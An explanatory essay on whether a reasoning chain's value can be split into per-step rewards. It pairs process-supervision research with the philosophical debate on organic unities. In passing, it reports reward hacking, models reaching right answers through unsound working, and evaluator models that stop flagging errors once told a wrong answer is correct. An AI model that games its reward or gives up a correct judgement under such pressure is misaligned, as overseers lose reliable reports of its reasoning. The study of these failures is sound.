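# Whether the value of a reasoning chain can be divided into rewards for its steps

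## What are step rewards, and what would it mean for them to add up?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On an algebra problem, it writes a series of short passages that set up an equation, carry out a calculation or check an earlier line. Each passage is a step, and the whole series is a reasoning chain. Developers train these models partly by scoring what they write, and they can score the finished chain or each step separately. The score for a single step is a step reward. The simplest way to calculate a chain's value from its step rewards is to add them up, but the total is right only if the value of the chain is the sum of the values of its steps.

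In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes a chain as a task *x*, a run of steps *z*₁ to *z*ₜ, and an answer *y*. The prefix is the task plus the steps so far. The policy is the model, viewed as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next step after a prefix. A verdict is a judgement on the whole chain, such as "the answer is right".

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several chains for a problem, a checker scores each one, and training makes high-scoring chains more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In the simplest version, a chain's single score sets the size and direction of the adjustment for every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. If a 200-token chain ends in a wrong answer, every token in it becomes less probable, even if only one line is at fault. Credit assignment is the problem of finding out which steps deserve the credit or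 the blame. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes it as attributing the correctness of the whole chain to the steps that cause it.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model on verdicts on final answers or whole chains, while process supervision uses scores for single steps. Either kind of data can train a reward model, a second model that does the scoring. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built one of each in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, mostly from automatic checks of the final answer. Their process reward model (PRM) learned from PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps that people had marked as positive, negative or neutral.

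The human labelers marked steps only up to the first incorrect one. For a correct solution, both kinds of supervision therefore give the same information, that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, process supervision also shows where it went wrong. Lightman and colleagues tested the two reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks one. On recent mathematics and science exam questions, the PRM picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time and the ORM 63.8%. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the form of supervision may not explain the whole gap, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

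According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), developers now use PRMs to rank finished chains, guide a search while a chain is still being generated, and supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The standard PRM in the survey computes its score from the task and all the steps so far. This score is a context-dependent step reward, because the same line can score differently after a different beginning. In some designs, later steps also affect the scores of earlier ones. A context-free step reward would be the same for a given step in any chain.

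An outcome reward is reliable where a trustworthy checker exists, but it comes once per chain and gives no direct information about which steps helped. Process rewards are more detailed, but they usually come from a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased or badly calibrated. They are also open to reward hacking, where the policy gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

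### An example with two steps

Suppose a model solves 12 × 15 − 30 by multiplying and then subtracting 30 from the result. The only possible error in the multiplication is getting 170 instead of 180, and the only possible error in the subtraction is getting a result 10 too high. Each step can be right or wrong, so there are four possible chains.

| Multiplication | Subtraction | Final answer | Verdict "right answer" | Verdict "every step valid" |
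|---|---|---|---|---|
| right (180) | right | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong (170) | right | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| right (180) | wrong | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| wrong (170) | wrong | 150 | 1 | 0 |

The subtraction in the 140 chain counts as right because 170 − 30 is 140. Not everyone follows this convention. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses training labels that record only the position of the first error, because the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous.

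The two verdicts differ only on the chain with two errors, where the second mistake cancels out the first. Anyone who cares only about the number 150 will accept that chain, but a teacher marking the working will not.

Recent models sometimes reach right answers through faulty working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. In 130 solutions the answer was right and the working had no errors, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right although the working contained an error.

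Most of those 24 errors had little effect. Eight were in an exploratory branch or were corrected before the model concluded, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions relied on a faulty argument. In one, the model had to count how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as equal and then used a wrong frequency, but the count was correct because the true values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14. The figure of 24 is rough. When the physicists and a separate panel of AI reviewers both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, and an author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases.

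Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained with rewards for final answers alone. Some of its right answers contained sign errors that did not affect the result because the question asked for an absolute value. Others relied on coincidences like striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. They then gave larger models 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5-thinking produced a right answer with unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. Those questions were chosen for being prone to the problem, so the rates do not apply to ordinary questions.

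### Reward, prefix value and advantage

A step's reward is whatever number the trainer chooses to give it. A prefix value is the expected verdict if a particular policy continues from that prefix. For a right-or-wrong outcome, *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) defines it as the probability of eventual success. A step's advantage is how much it changes the prefix value.

Suppose a policy multiplies correctly 80% of the time and subtracts correctly 90% of the time, whatever number it starts from. Under the verdict "right answer", the value before any step is

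0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

where the second term is the chance of making both errors. After a correct multiplication the value is 0.9, so that step has an advantage of +0.16. After a wrong one it is 0.1, an advantage of −0.64. Now look at what happens after the wrong multiplication. A correct subtraction leads to 140 and takes the value from 0.1 to 0, an advantage of −0.1. A wrong subtraction leads to 150 and takes it from 0.1 to 1, an advantage of +0.9. Measured this way, the model does better by making a second mistake.

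These numbers depend on the policy and the verdict as much as on the step. If the policy subtracted correctly 99% of the time, the value after the wrong multiplication would be 0.01. If the verdict were "every step valid", that value would be 0 for any policy, and nothing the model did next would change it.

Researchers use the term "process reward model" for models that estimate different things. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses it for a model of step correctness and notes that others use it for something closer to a value function. The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix, and *AgentPRM* (2025) likewise trains its model to predict expected future success after an action. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for advantages because a step can lower the chance of success and still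 leave the chain in a position that looks good. In its worked example, one step lowers the chance by 0.05 and another, from a different prefix, raises it by 0.20.

The line "170 − 30 = 140" shows how much the three can differ. A model of step correctness that follows the convention in the table should give it 1. Its value under "right answer" is 0, and its advantage under the policy above is −0.1. A claim that step rewards add up means little unless it specifies which of these numbers are being added.

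### Three questions that are easy to confuse

One question is whether step rewards can be chosen so that their sum equals the verdict on every chain. If the rewards may depend on context, a trainer can do this by giving the multiplication a reward of zero and the subtraction a reward equal to the verdict. With context-free rewards, the trainer can choose only four numbers, one each for a right multiplication, a wrong multiplication, a right subtraction and a wrong subtraction, and no choice of them reproduces either verdict in the table.

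Much of the theory starts by defining the total reward of a chain as the sum of the rewards at its steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) do this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, then ask what can be learned when only the total is visible. Bista also writes the process reward as a sum, in which each term may depend on everything up to that step. Because these are definitions, they do not establish that a given verdict on a piece of reasoning is made up of parts that each have their own value.

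Whether a chain's value is made of such parts depends on whether a correct subtraction has a value that it brings to any chain, whatever the multiplication was like. The rewards just described cannot settle this. They add up perfectly, but they give a correct subtraction 1 after 180 and 0 after 170, and they give a wrong subtraction 1 after 170. The wrong subtraction is not better work; it gets more because the rewards record how the chain came out. Philosophers have long disputed the same point about wholes and parts in general, and there too a correct total can leave open where the value lies.

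The remaining practical question is whether a model trained on the sum of some step rewards will reason well. The sum can differ from the value of the whole chain and still push training in the right direction. In the example, a reward of 1 for each valid step gives totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. These totals match neither verdict, but the flawless chain still scores highest.

Small error rates matter more in long chains. Emadi considers a process of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but if the errors are independent, the probability that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Where a single error invalidates the chain, as in a proof, training a model with a reward for each correct step can produce chains that are usually invalid even though most of their steps are correct.

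### Why it matters for training and oversight

The choice of verdict determines what the model learns to repeat. In group-relative training, a common method for reasoning models, the model writes several chains for one problem. Each chain's adjustment is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the four example chains form one group and only right answers are rewarded, the adjustments are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so the chain with two errors is reinforced as strongly as the flawless one. If the reward instead requires every step to be valid, only the flawless chain gets a positive adjustment, and the other three get the same negative one, whether they contain one error or two. Step rewards could make finer distinctions than either verdict, provided the trainer knows what reward each step should get.

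If the value of each step doesn't depend on the other steps, people or monitoring models can oversee a long chain by checking it in pieces and combining the results. Otherwise, they will miss some faults unless they read the pieces together. Emadi gives the example of a proof step that looks irregular by itself but is valid in context. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is the safer method because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. That argument depends on the step scores tracking what people would endorse in the chain as a whole.

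Evidence suggests that a judgement of the whole solution affects judgements of its steps. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. When the final answer was wrong, knowing the correct one raised the share of faulty solutions the models caught by 0.299. When the final answer was right but the working was faulty, the share changed by −0.083, with an interval that included zero, so there was no sign that knowing the answer helped. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one. In 177 cases, a model had earlier located the first error exactly without being given any answer. In 98 of these, it judged the same solution free of errors after being told its answer was correct.

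## What do organicism and conditionalism say about wholes and parts?

The modern philosophical debate about wholes and parts starts with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Its principle of organic unities is that we should not assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. An organic unity is a whole whose value differs from that sum.

Moore's first example was the experience of seeing something beautiful. He thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and that consciousness by itself has little value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, adds that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. According to Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, Moore's contemporary Hastings Rashdall considered the principle just "a new and striking way of stating a very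 old truth".

### Moore's principle and the isolation test

Moore was writing about intrinsic value, the value something has in itself and not because of what it leads to. He distinguished the parts of a valuable whole from the means of producing it. Suppose someone takes a train to a gallery to see a painting. The train ride is only a means, and seeing the painting would have been just as good if she could have got there without it. The painting is part of the experience, which could not exist without it. Even so, Moore thought that such a part may have no more intrinsic value than the train ride, so a valuable whole need not have valuable parts.

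Moore also believed that a part has the same intrinsic value inside a whole as outside it, because he thought intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to anything else. He did not state this view of intrinsic value explicitly until 1922, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) says *Principia Ethica* already relies on it. In Hurka's example, two things are worth 5 each by themselves and 15 together. On Moore's view, each is still worth 5 in the whole, so the extra 5 must belong to the combination.

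Moore tested how much intrinsic value something has by imagining it existing entirely by itself. He thought that a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruelty would be worse than no universe at all, which would make cruelty bad in itself as well as harmful. The philosopher Noah Lemos defends organic unities but finds this test unhelpful because nothing can exist in total isolation. For example, John's being pleased at noon requires at least John and noon. Lemos prefers a version of the test in which we consider a state only as described and ignore everything connected with it (Zimmerman, 2015, *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*).

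Moore used two similar phrases for different quantities. The value of something "as a whole" is the value that comes only from the combination of its parts. Its value "on the whole" is the total:

value on the whole = value as a whole + sum of the values of the parts.

Moore's main illustration was punishment. Suppose a criminal's wickedness is worth −10, the pain of punishment is worth −4, and the fit between the two is worth +6 as a whole. The value on the whole is −10 − 4 + 6 = −8, which is better than the −10 of unpunished wickedness. Adding a second bad thing has improved the total, even without counting any deterrent effect. If the pain were worth −7, the total would be −11 and the punishment would make things worse. Moore accepted that too much pain would have this result, and he saw no reason to think that a crime and its punishment are ever good on the whole.

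Heathwood notes that the principle is used in the problem of evil as well as in the theory of punishment. The problem of evil is the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow bad things. If a better whole can require a bad part, God might reasonably prefer a world that contains that part.

### The conditionalist alternative

Conditionalists explain the same cases by saying that the parts change in value. Heathwood traces the idea to Kant, who held that happiness is good in itself only when the happy person has a good will. Hurka (1998), in *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, names Christine Korsgaard as a modern defender. On her reading, a part of an organic unity can gain or lose value when it enters the whole, so the whole needs no value beyond that of its parts.

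Conditionalism requires a looser notion than Moore's intrinsic value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties, from final value, which a thing has for its own sake. Moore treated the two as one. If they are different, something could be valuable for its own sake because of its history or its place in people's lives. Proposed examples include a pen owned by Abraham Lincoln, a dress owned by Princess Diana and, from Korsgaard, a mink coat, though other philosophers deny that such objects have final value.

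In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Jonathan Dancy argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context. Jonas Olson (2004) defends conditionalism about final value against what he calls intrinsicalism, the view that a thing's final value depends only on its intrinsic features.

Philosophers in this debate use "holism" in different senses. Hurka calls Moore's position holistic because it gives the whole a value of its own. Dancy calls his own position holism because it says the value of each part depends on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* follows Dancy and describes Moore as an atomist. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, counts both Moore and Dancy as holists.

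| Author | Parts keep their value and the whole can add more | Parts change in value with the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Hurka, 1998 | holistic interpretation | conditionality interpretation |
| Hurka, 2003 | holistic interpretation | variability interpretation |
| Fletcher | Moorean value holism | Dancyan value holism |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | atomism | holism |
| Olson | intrinsicalism | conditionalism |

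Olson's terms do not match the columns exactly, because an intrinsicalist could deny that there are any organic unities. "Organicism" is a clearer name for Moore's position. "Atomism" can then refer to the view that both sides reject, that parts have fixed values and a whole is worth exactly their sum.

### Two assumptions behind atomism

In *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), Campbell Brown relates the positions by identifying two assumptions that together imply atomism. Additivism is the claim that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Invariabilism is the claim that a thing has the same value in every context.

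Write V(x) for the value of x taken alone, and V(x in w) for its value as a part of a whole w. If w consists of x and y, which do not overlap, additivism gives

V(w) = V(x in w) + V(y in w).

Invariabilism allows us to replace V(x in w) with V(x), and V(y in w) with V(y). The result is

V(w) = V(x) + V(y),

which is atomism. Brown considers atomism absurd, so at least one of the assumptions has to go. Moore gives up additivism, and Dancy gives up invariabilism.

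Dancy gives up more than that. Fletcher points out that Dancy distinguishes the value a part has within a whole from the value it contributes to the whole, which can be smaller. On Dancy's view, a whole can therefore be worth less than the sum of the values its parts have within it, but never more. In Moore's example of seeing something beautiful, Dancy would have to attribute all the extra value to a rise in the value of the parts.

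### Pleasure at another person's pain

Suppose John is pleased that Mary is in pain. Most people think this is worse than if he felt nothing. Zimmerman assigns illustrative values of +5 to John's pleasure and −10 to his being pleased at Mary's pain, which gives a value as a whole of −15. If Mary really is in pain, we can add −8 for her suffering.

| Account | John's pleasure | Mary's pain | Value as a whole | Total |
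|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomism | +5 | −8 | none | −3 |
| Organicism | +5 | −8 | −15 | −18 |
| Conditionalism, if the pleasure changes | −10 | −8 | none | −18 |
| Conditionalism, if the pain changes | +5 | −23 | none | −18 |

Mary's pain alone would be worth −8. According to the atomist, John improves the situation to −3 by enjoying her pain. Heathwood gives this as a reason to doubt that values simply add up.

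The other three accounts agree on the total. Hurka argues that organicists and conditionalists can always reach the same conclusions about overall value. A conditionalist can take the value the organicist assigns to the combination and add it to one of the parts. An organicist can assign to the combination the amount by which the conditionalist changes the value of the parts. For example, if the conditionalist lowers the value of John's pleasure from +5 to −10, the organicist can leave it at +5 and assign −15 to the combination. Judgements about which of two situations is better therefore cannot show that one account is right and the other wrong.

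Hurka thinks a difference remains, because one account can suit a particular evaluative view better than the other. He tests this on beauty, posthumous achievement, deserved and compassionate pain, and undeserved and malicious pleasure. Deserved pain seems to fit organicism. A person who approves of a punishment can still regret the suffering, which makes sense if the suffering is just as bad and the improvement lies in the combination. Many people find nothing to welcome in malicious pleasure, even in the pleasure itself, and a conditionalist can accommodate this by counting the pleasure as bad.

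Beauty is a harder case. Hurka suggests that a beautiful thing becomes more valuable when someone admires it, since admiring something with no value of its own would be a kind of mistake. Lemos doubts this, because people admire a skilful tennis shot or a well-cut suit without thinking it is good in itself.

The table also raises a problem for conditionalists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brown asks why the pleasure should become bad because of its object, rather than the pain becoming worse because someone enjoys it. Organicists avoid this question by attributing the badness to the combination.

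A conditionalist has a partial answer. John may be mistaken in thinking that Mary is in pain. His pleasure would still seem malicious, even though there would be no actual pain that could have become worse. Zimmerman warns against drawing a conclusion from this too quickly, because the pain John imagines might itself count as part of his state of mind.

### Arguments from reasons and attitudes

Since the totals can always agree, organicists and conditionalists have to argue on other grounds. Dancy argues from a link between values and reasons that he regards as essential. Moore accepted that a thing's existence can be far more desirable in one setting than in another, even though its own value is the same in both. For example, if a dull patch of paint holds a picture together, there is a strong reason to preserve it, but for Moore it has no more intrinsic value on the canvas than it would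 have by itself. If a reason to protect something has to reflect that thing's value, the patch must have become more valuable.

An organicist can reply that the reason comes from the value of the picture. Brown claims that invariabilism preserves a necessary connection between values and reasons, one that Dancy himself endorses. The appeal to reasons is therefore inconclusive. If both sides rank every complete outcome in the same order, they agree about which outcome there is most reason to choose. They can disagree only about reasons that concern a part by itself, such as a reason to be glad or sorry that John is pleased.

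Olson concentrates on reasons of this kind. He assumes that final value is closely connected with the attitudes that are appropriate towards a thing, and argues that conditionalism fits those attitudes better. He objects that intrinsicalists have trouble saying where value is located. In John's case, the organicist attributes the badness to a combination, although it is the pleasure that seems objectionable. Olson also thinks that intrinsicalism leads to "evaluative schizophrenia", because if the pleasure is good in itself, we should apparently welcome it while deploring the state it is part of.

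Brown's other argument against Dancy is that conditionalists posit more values than they need. They give the same thing one value when it is alone and other values when it is part of something else. Brown thinks we need only its value taken as a whole.

Fletcher replied that organicists need as many judgements as conditionalists do. In his example, A enjoys believing that B admires him. The pleasure is worth +5, and B's actual attitude is worth +5 if it is admiration, 0 if indifference and −5 if loathing. The organicist might value the three combinations at +20, +3 and −10. None of these numbers follows from the values of the parts, so the organicist has to judge each combination separately. A conditionalist also makes three judgements, one for the value of the pleasure in each context.

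Fletcher also suspects organicists of changing the subject. If we learn that a punished man was innocent, we think worse of his punishment. We seem to be judging the same punishment differently, not judging a new object made up of the punishment and his innocence. Fletcher concludes that the case for preferring Moore to Dancy remains at least unproven, though he does not claim that this refutes Moore.

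Conditionalism has its own drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it makes the isolation test unreliable, because something that would be good alone may not be good in other surroundings. So a conditionalist needs another way to determine the value of John's pleasure when it is directed at Mary's pain.

### Doubts about whether organic unities exist

Zimmerman shares Olson's unease about treating John's pleasure as good, but he keeps a version of the isolation test. He rejects the assumption, usually shared by organicists and conditionalists, that the bare state of John's being pleased has some value. That description leaves out what John is pleased about, which could be a friend's success or an enemy's injury. Zimmerman calls such a state evaluatively inadequate, meaning neither good, bad, nor neutral. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is described fully enough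 to have a value, and it is bad. Since the bare state of his being pleased isn't good, Zimmerman has no good part to explain away.

To show that the idea is useful elsewhere, Zimmerman considers a simple hedonism on which a pleasure's value is its duration multiplied by its intensity, so a pleasure with duration 10 and intensity 5 is worth 50. The statement that John is pleased includes neither number, so we can't calculate the value of his pleasure from it.

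Organicists could answer that pleasure considered by itself is plainly good. Zimmerman thinks they may be confusing two states. "John is pleased" leaves open whether the pleasure is innocent or malicious, whereas "John is just pleased" excludes both. The second state might well be good, but it is not part of John's malicious pleasure.

Lemos objects that if neither John's being pleased nor Jane's being in pain has any value, we should have no preference between them for their own sakes, yet surely it is fitting to prefer the pleasure. Zimmerman answers that the preference is really between the more specific states behind these two descriptions. Simple hedonism implies that the specific pleasure is good and the specific pain bad. Lemos maintains that thinking about the two bare states alone is enough to require the preference, so the dispute rests on conflicting intuitions.

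Zimmerman's theory also has to avoid double counting. Suppose John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. This state contains the state of being pleased at her pain while sitting, which contains the state of being pleased at her pain. If each of the three is worth −10, adding the two smaller states gives −20, although the whole is worth only −10. Zimmerman avoids this by adding only basic values, which are the values of states that have value but whose parts have none. A claim about sums therefore depends on which parts are counted. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that additivity matters only where parts and wholes can exist independently.

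Compassion is more difficult for Zimmerman. If Jane is pained by Mary's pain, Jane's suffering seems bad, but her compassion as a whole seems better than that suffering alone. Both attitudes are fitting, so he cannot say that the suffering has no value. He suggests that the compassion has another part that is good, Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion, which offsets the pain. He admits that he has no argument that the values balance in this way, but he sees no good reason to deny it.

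Organicists had already resisted a similar move. W. D. Ross, an early defender of organic unities, argued that a relation between the elements of a whole cannot fairly count as another element. Zimmerman replies that this is less clear when the whole is a state rather than an object. Still, if one may always add another part to make the sum match the value of the whole, no counterexample is possible. Zimmerman concludes only that Moore was too confident. He also doubts that much depends on the dispute, because both sides usually evaluate the wholes in the same way.

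### Which part changed in value?

Conditionalism may seem to offer a practical advantage over organicism. If the parts change in the right way, their values still add up, and perhaps we could measure goodness as we measure length or weight. The philosopher Erik Carlson argues that this advantage is probably an illusion. His argument depends on a condition called monotonicity. Let ac be the whole made of a and c, and bc the whole made of b and c. Monotonicity requires that

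a is better than b if and only if ac is better than bc.

If the value of each whole is the sum of the values of its parts, a + c must compare with b + c in the same way as a compares with b, because c adds the same amount to both. Additive measurement is impossible when this condition fails.

An example from Roderick Chisholm, another defender of organic unities, seems to violate the condition. Let a and c be beautiful paintings that look exactly alike, and let b be a beautiful piece of music. Contemplating a is slightly better than contemplating b. But contemplating the music and one painting seems better than contemplating both paintings, because it offers more variety.

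The conditionalist can try to remove the conflict by distinguishing two versions of monotonicity. I-monotonicity requires the comparison between a and b in any one situation to match the comparison between ac and bc in every situation. K-monotonicity requires the two comparisons to match only within each situation. A conditionalist can reject I-monotonicity and say that the music becomes better than the painting in situations where someone contemplates both the music and a painting. The music and the painting together are then better as well, so K-monotonicity holds.

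Carlson asks why the music's value should be the one that changes. Suppose that each painting is worth 6 alone, the music is worth 5 alone, and the music with one painting is worth 14, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate values. The extra 3 could be added to the music, raising it to 8, or equally well to the painting c, raising it to 9. If it is added to c, the painting a, at 6, is still better than the music, at 5, even though the music with c is better than the two paintings together, so K-monotonicity fails. The only reason for choosing the music seems to be that this choice preserves K-monotonicity.

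In cases of punishment, the required choice looks wrong as well as arbitrary. Suppose Alf and Beth commit equally bad crimes. It is better for Beth's punishment to accompany her own crime than Alf's. By K-monotonicity, Beth's crime must then be less bad than Alf's when she is punished. It is more plausible that the crimes remain equally bad and Beth's punishment is less bad when it follows her own crime.

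Another difficulty arises when nobody is punished. The two crimes are then equally bad, so K-monotonicity implies that the two possible combinations of crime and punishment are equally bad too. But punishing the guilty person would be better than punishing the innocent one, even if nobody is actually punished.

The conditionalist might respond that only things that actually exist or occur have value. Carlson considers this too drastic, because it is better for Cecil to be happy at a given time than unhappy, although no situation could contain both states. Comparing them requires a scale that works across situations, which brings back the original problem. Without such a scale, there may be too few combinations for addition to be meaningful. Suppose the only combination in a situation is bc, and the ranking from best to worst is bc, a, b, c. The values 3.5, 3, 2 and 1.5 fit this ranking as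 well as 10, 3, 2 and 1.5 do, but only the first set makes the value of bc the sum of the values of b and c.

This argument removes one reason for preferring conditionalism, but it does not show that parts keep their value in every whole. It has less force against Dancy, who does not accept additivism anyway. Lemos makes a similar but broader objection that anyone who explains the value of a whole by changes in its parts should be able to say which parts changed and by how much, whereas Moore never claimed to derive the value of the whole from its parts. But the organicist's figure of −15 in John's case cannot explain why the total is what it is, because we reached that figure by subtracting the value of his pleasure from a total we had already accepted.

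### Wholes that unfold over time

In Moore's example of seeing something beautiful, the parts exist together, whereas J. David Velleman's "Well-Being and Time" (1991) concerns a person's life, whose parts come one after another. Chappell notes in *Value Holism* that utilitarians have traditionally calculated the value of a life by adding up the value of its parts. Heathwood cites Velleman for the opposing idea that the direction of a life matters. A life that gets steadily better may be better than one that gets steadily worse, even if the days in each have the same total value.

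Two lives might each have four periods, worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to the person living the first life and 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the person living the second. Both sums are 20. If the improving life is better, its value must depend on the order of the periods as well as on how good each would be alone.

An organicist can keep all eight numbers and add a value for the improving life's shape. A conditionalist can say that the good periods are worth more when they follow bad ones, or that early hardship is less bad when it leads to something better. Either change could produce the same total, so Carlson's question about which part changed arises again.

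The conditionalist's answer is stranger when the parts are periods of a life, because later events can then change the value of earlier ones. If an early period becomes less bad because of what happens twenty years later, nobody can know its final value while living through it. Someone who believes that a person's well-being at a moment depends only on that moment must reject this answer, and either add a separate value for the whole life or deny that the order of events matters for its own sake.

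Fred Feldman's work suggests a way to deny that order itself matters. Heathwood cites him for the possibility that an improving life, like a varied one, is good mainly because of its effects. For instance, doing the same thing every day causes boredom, which already lowers the value of the days on which the person feels it. The examples are persuasive only if we keep such effects out of them, which is hard. If a declining life makes a person miserable in old age, the values assigned to the later years should already include that misery. To test whether order itself matters, we have to imagine that the person is exactly as well off in each period as we have specified, and then ask whether the improving life still seems better.

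## Can every verdict on a chain be written as a sum of step rewards?

Every verdict on a chain can be written as a sum of step rewards if the reward for a step may depend on the prefix before it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give a recipe that works for any way of scoring chains with numbers. They were studying a claim by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. They wanted to find out exactly which goals fit that description, and how much the answer changes with what the rewards may depend on.

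### A sum that always works

Let h be a prefix, t the next step, and h·t the longer prefix that includes t. Let u be a function that gives every prefix a number, and let it equal the verdict when the chain is finished. The reward for step t after prefix h is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

which is the change in u that the step brings about. Over a chain of three steps, with h₀ for the bare problem and h₃ for the finished chain, the rewards add up to

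[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀).

Every intermediate number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If u(h₀) is 0, the total is the verdict.

The trainer can choose any numbers for unfinished prefixes. The table shows three choices for the problem 12 × 15 − 30 under the verdict "right answer". Each cell gives the reward for the multiplication, followed by the reward for the subtraction.

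| Chain | Verdict | Unfinished prefixes count as 0 | Unfinished prefixes count as their prefix value | Arbitrary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 1 | 0, +1 | +0.16, +0.10 | −3, +4 |
| wrong, right | 0 | 0, 0 | −0.64, −0.10 | +7, −7 |
| right, wrong | 0 | 0, 0 | +0.16, −0.90 | −3, +3 |
| wrong, wrong | 1 | 0, +1 | −0.64, +0.90 | +7, −6 |

The first choice puts the whole verdict on the last step, a standard arrangement for language models. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), for example, every token has a reward of 0 except the one that ends the response, which has the score for the whole response as its reward. The rewards in the second choice are the advantages of the policy described earlier. They add up to the verdict minus 0.74, the value before any step, which is the same for every chain. The third choice adds 7 points for a wrong multiplication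 and subtracts 3 for a correct one. Its totals are exact too, so an exact total is no evidence that the individual rewards are sensible.

Bowling and colleagues caution that a reward of this kind depends on the entire history, so an agent cannot in general compute it from its latest observation, and an agent or outside observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it at all. Memory is less of a problem for a written chain, because the whole prefix can be read. Knowing u is harder. If each of 10 steps can go two ways, there are 1,024 possible finished chains. Someone has to decide what each is worth before the recipe produces any trustworthy reward, so the rewards cannot explain those verdicts.

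### When each step has one fixed reward

Now suppose the rewards are context-free. Let a be the reward for a correct multiplication, b for a wrong one, c for a correct subtraction and d for a wrong one. The two verdicts "right answer" and "every step valid" agree about the first three chains:

a + c = 1

b + c = 0

a + d = 0

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives

b + d = −1.

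The chain with two errors must therefore be worth −1. The verdict on it is 1 if only the answer counts and 0 if every step must be valid, so no four numbers reproduce either verdict. Adding the same constant to every chain does not help, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

Any context-free sum of step rewards must give the flawless chain and the chain with two errors the same combined value as the two chains with one error, because both pairs contain the same four steps. But the first pair's combined value is 2 under "right answer" and 1 under "every step valid", while the second pair's is 0 under both.

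Step rewards can't work here even if a trainer needs them only to rank the chains correctly, not to match the exact numbers. Under "right answer", the correct subtraction has to score higher than the wrong one after 180 and lower after 170, so c would have to be both larger and smaller than d. Under "every step valid", the two subtractions have to tie after 170 but not after 180.

Longer chains are even harder to fit. If a chain has 10 steps that can each be right or wrong, there are 1,024 combinations, and the sum must match the verdict on each one. A context-free sum has only 11 adjustable numbers: a starting constant and, for each step, the difference between its rewards for being right and wrong.

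### Which goals allow rewards for single steps?

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences between uncertain prospects, such as an 80% chance of one chain and a 20% chance of another. They begin with four conditions for rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous:

- Completeness: any two prospects can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
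- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse prospect is exactly as good as any prospect that lies between them.

If preferences meet these four conditions, there is a function u such that the preferred prospect always has the higher expected u. The preferences of a trainer who compares policies by their average verdict always meet all four.

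Some reasonable standards violate independence. Suppose a developer wants as many right answers as possible but rejects any model whose working is unsound more than 10% of the time. Model A is right on 70% of questions and never unsound. Model B is right on 90% and unsound on 12%, so she chooses A. She then considers giving half of the questions to a third model, which is right half the time and never unsound. Combined with B, it is right on 70% and unsound on 6%, which is acceptable. Combined with A, it is right on only 60%, so she now prefers the combination with B. Bowling and colleagues make this point about constrained problems in general, where the aim is to maximise one total while keeping another within a limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that anyone who accepts Sutton's hypothesis has to rule out goals that are incomparable or have no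 common measure. A teacher who thinks that rigour and clarity cannot be traded against each other has such a goal.

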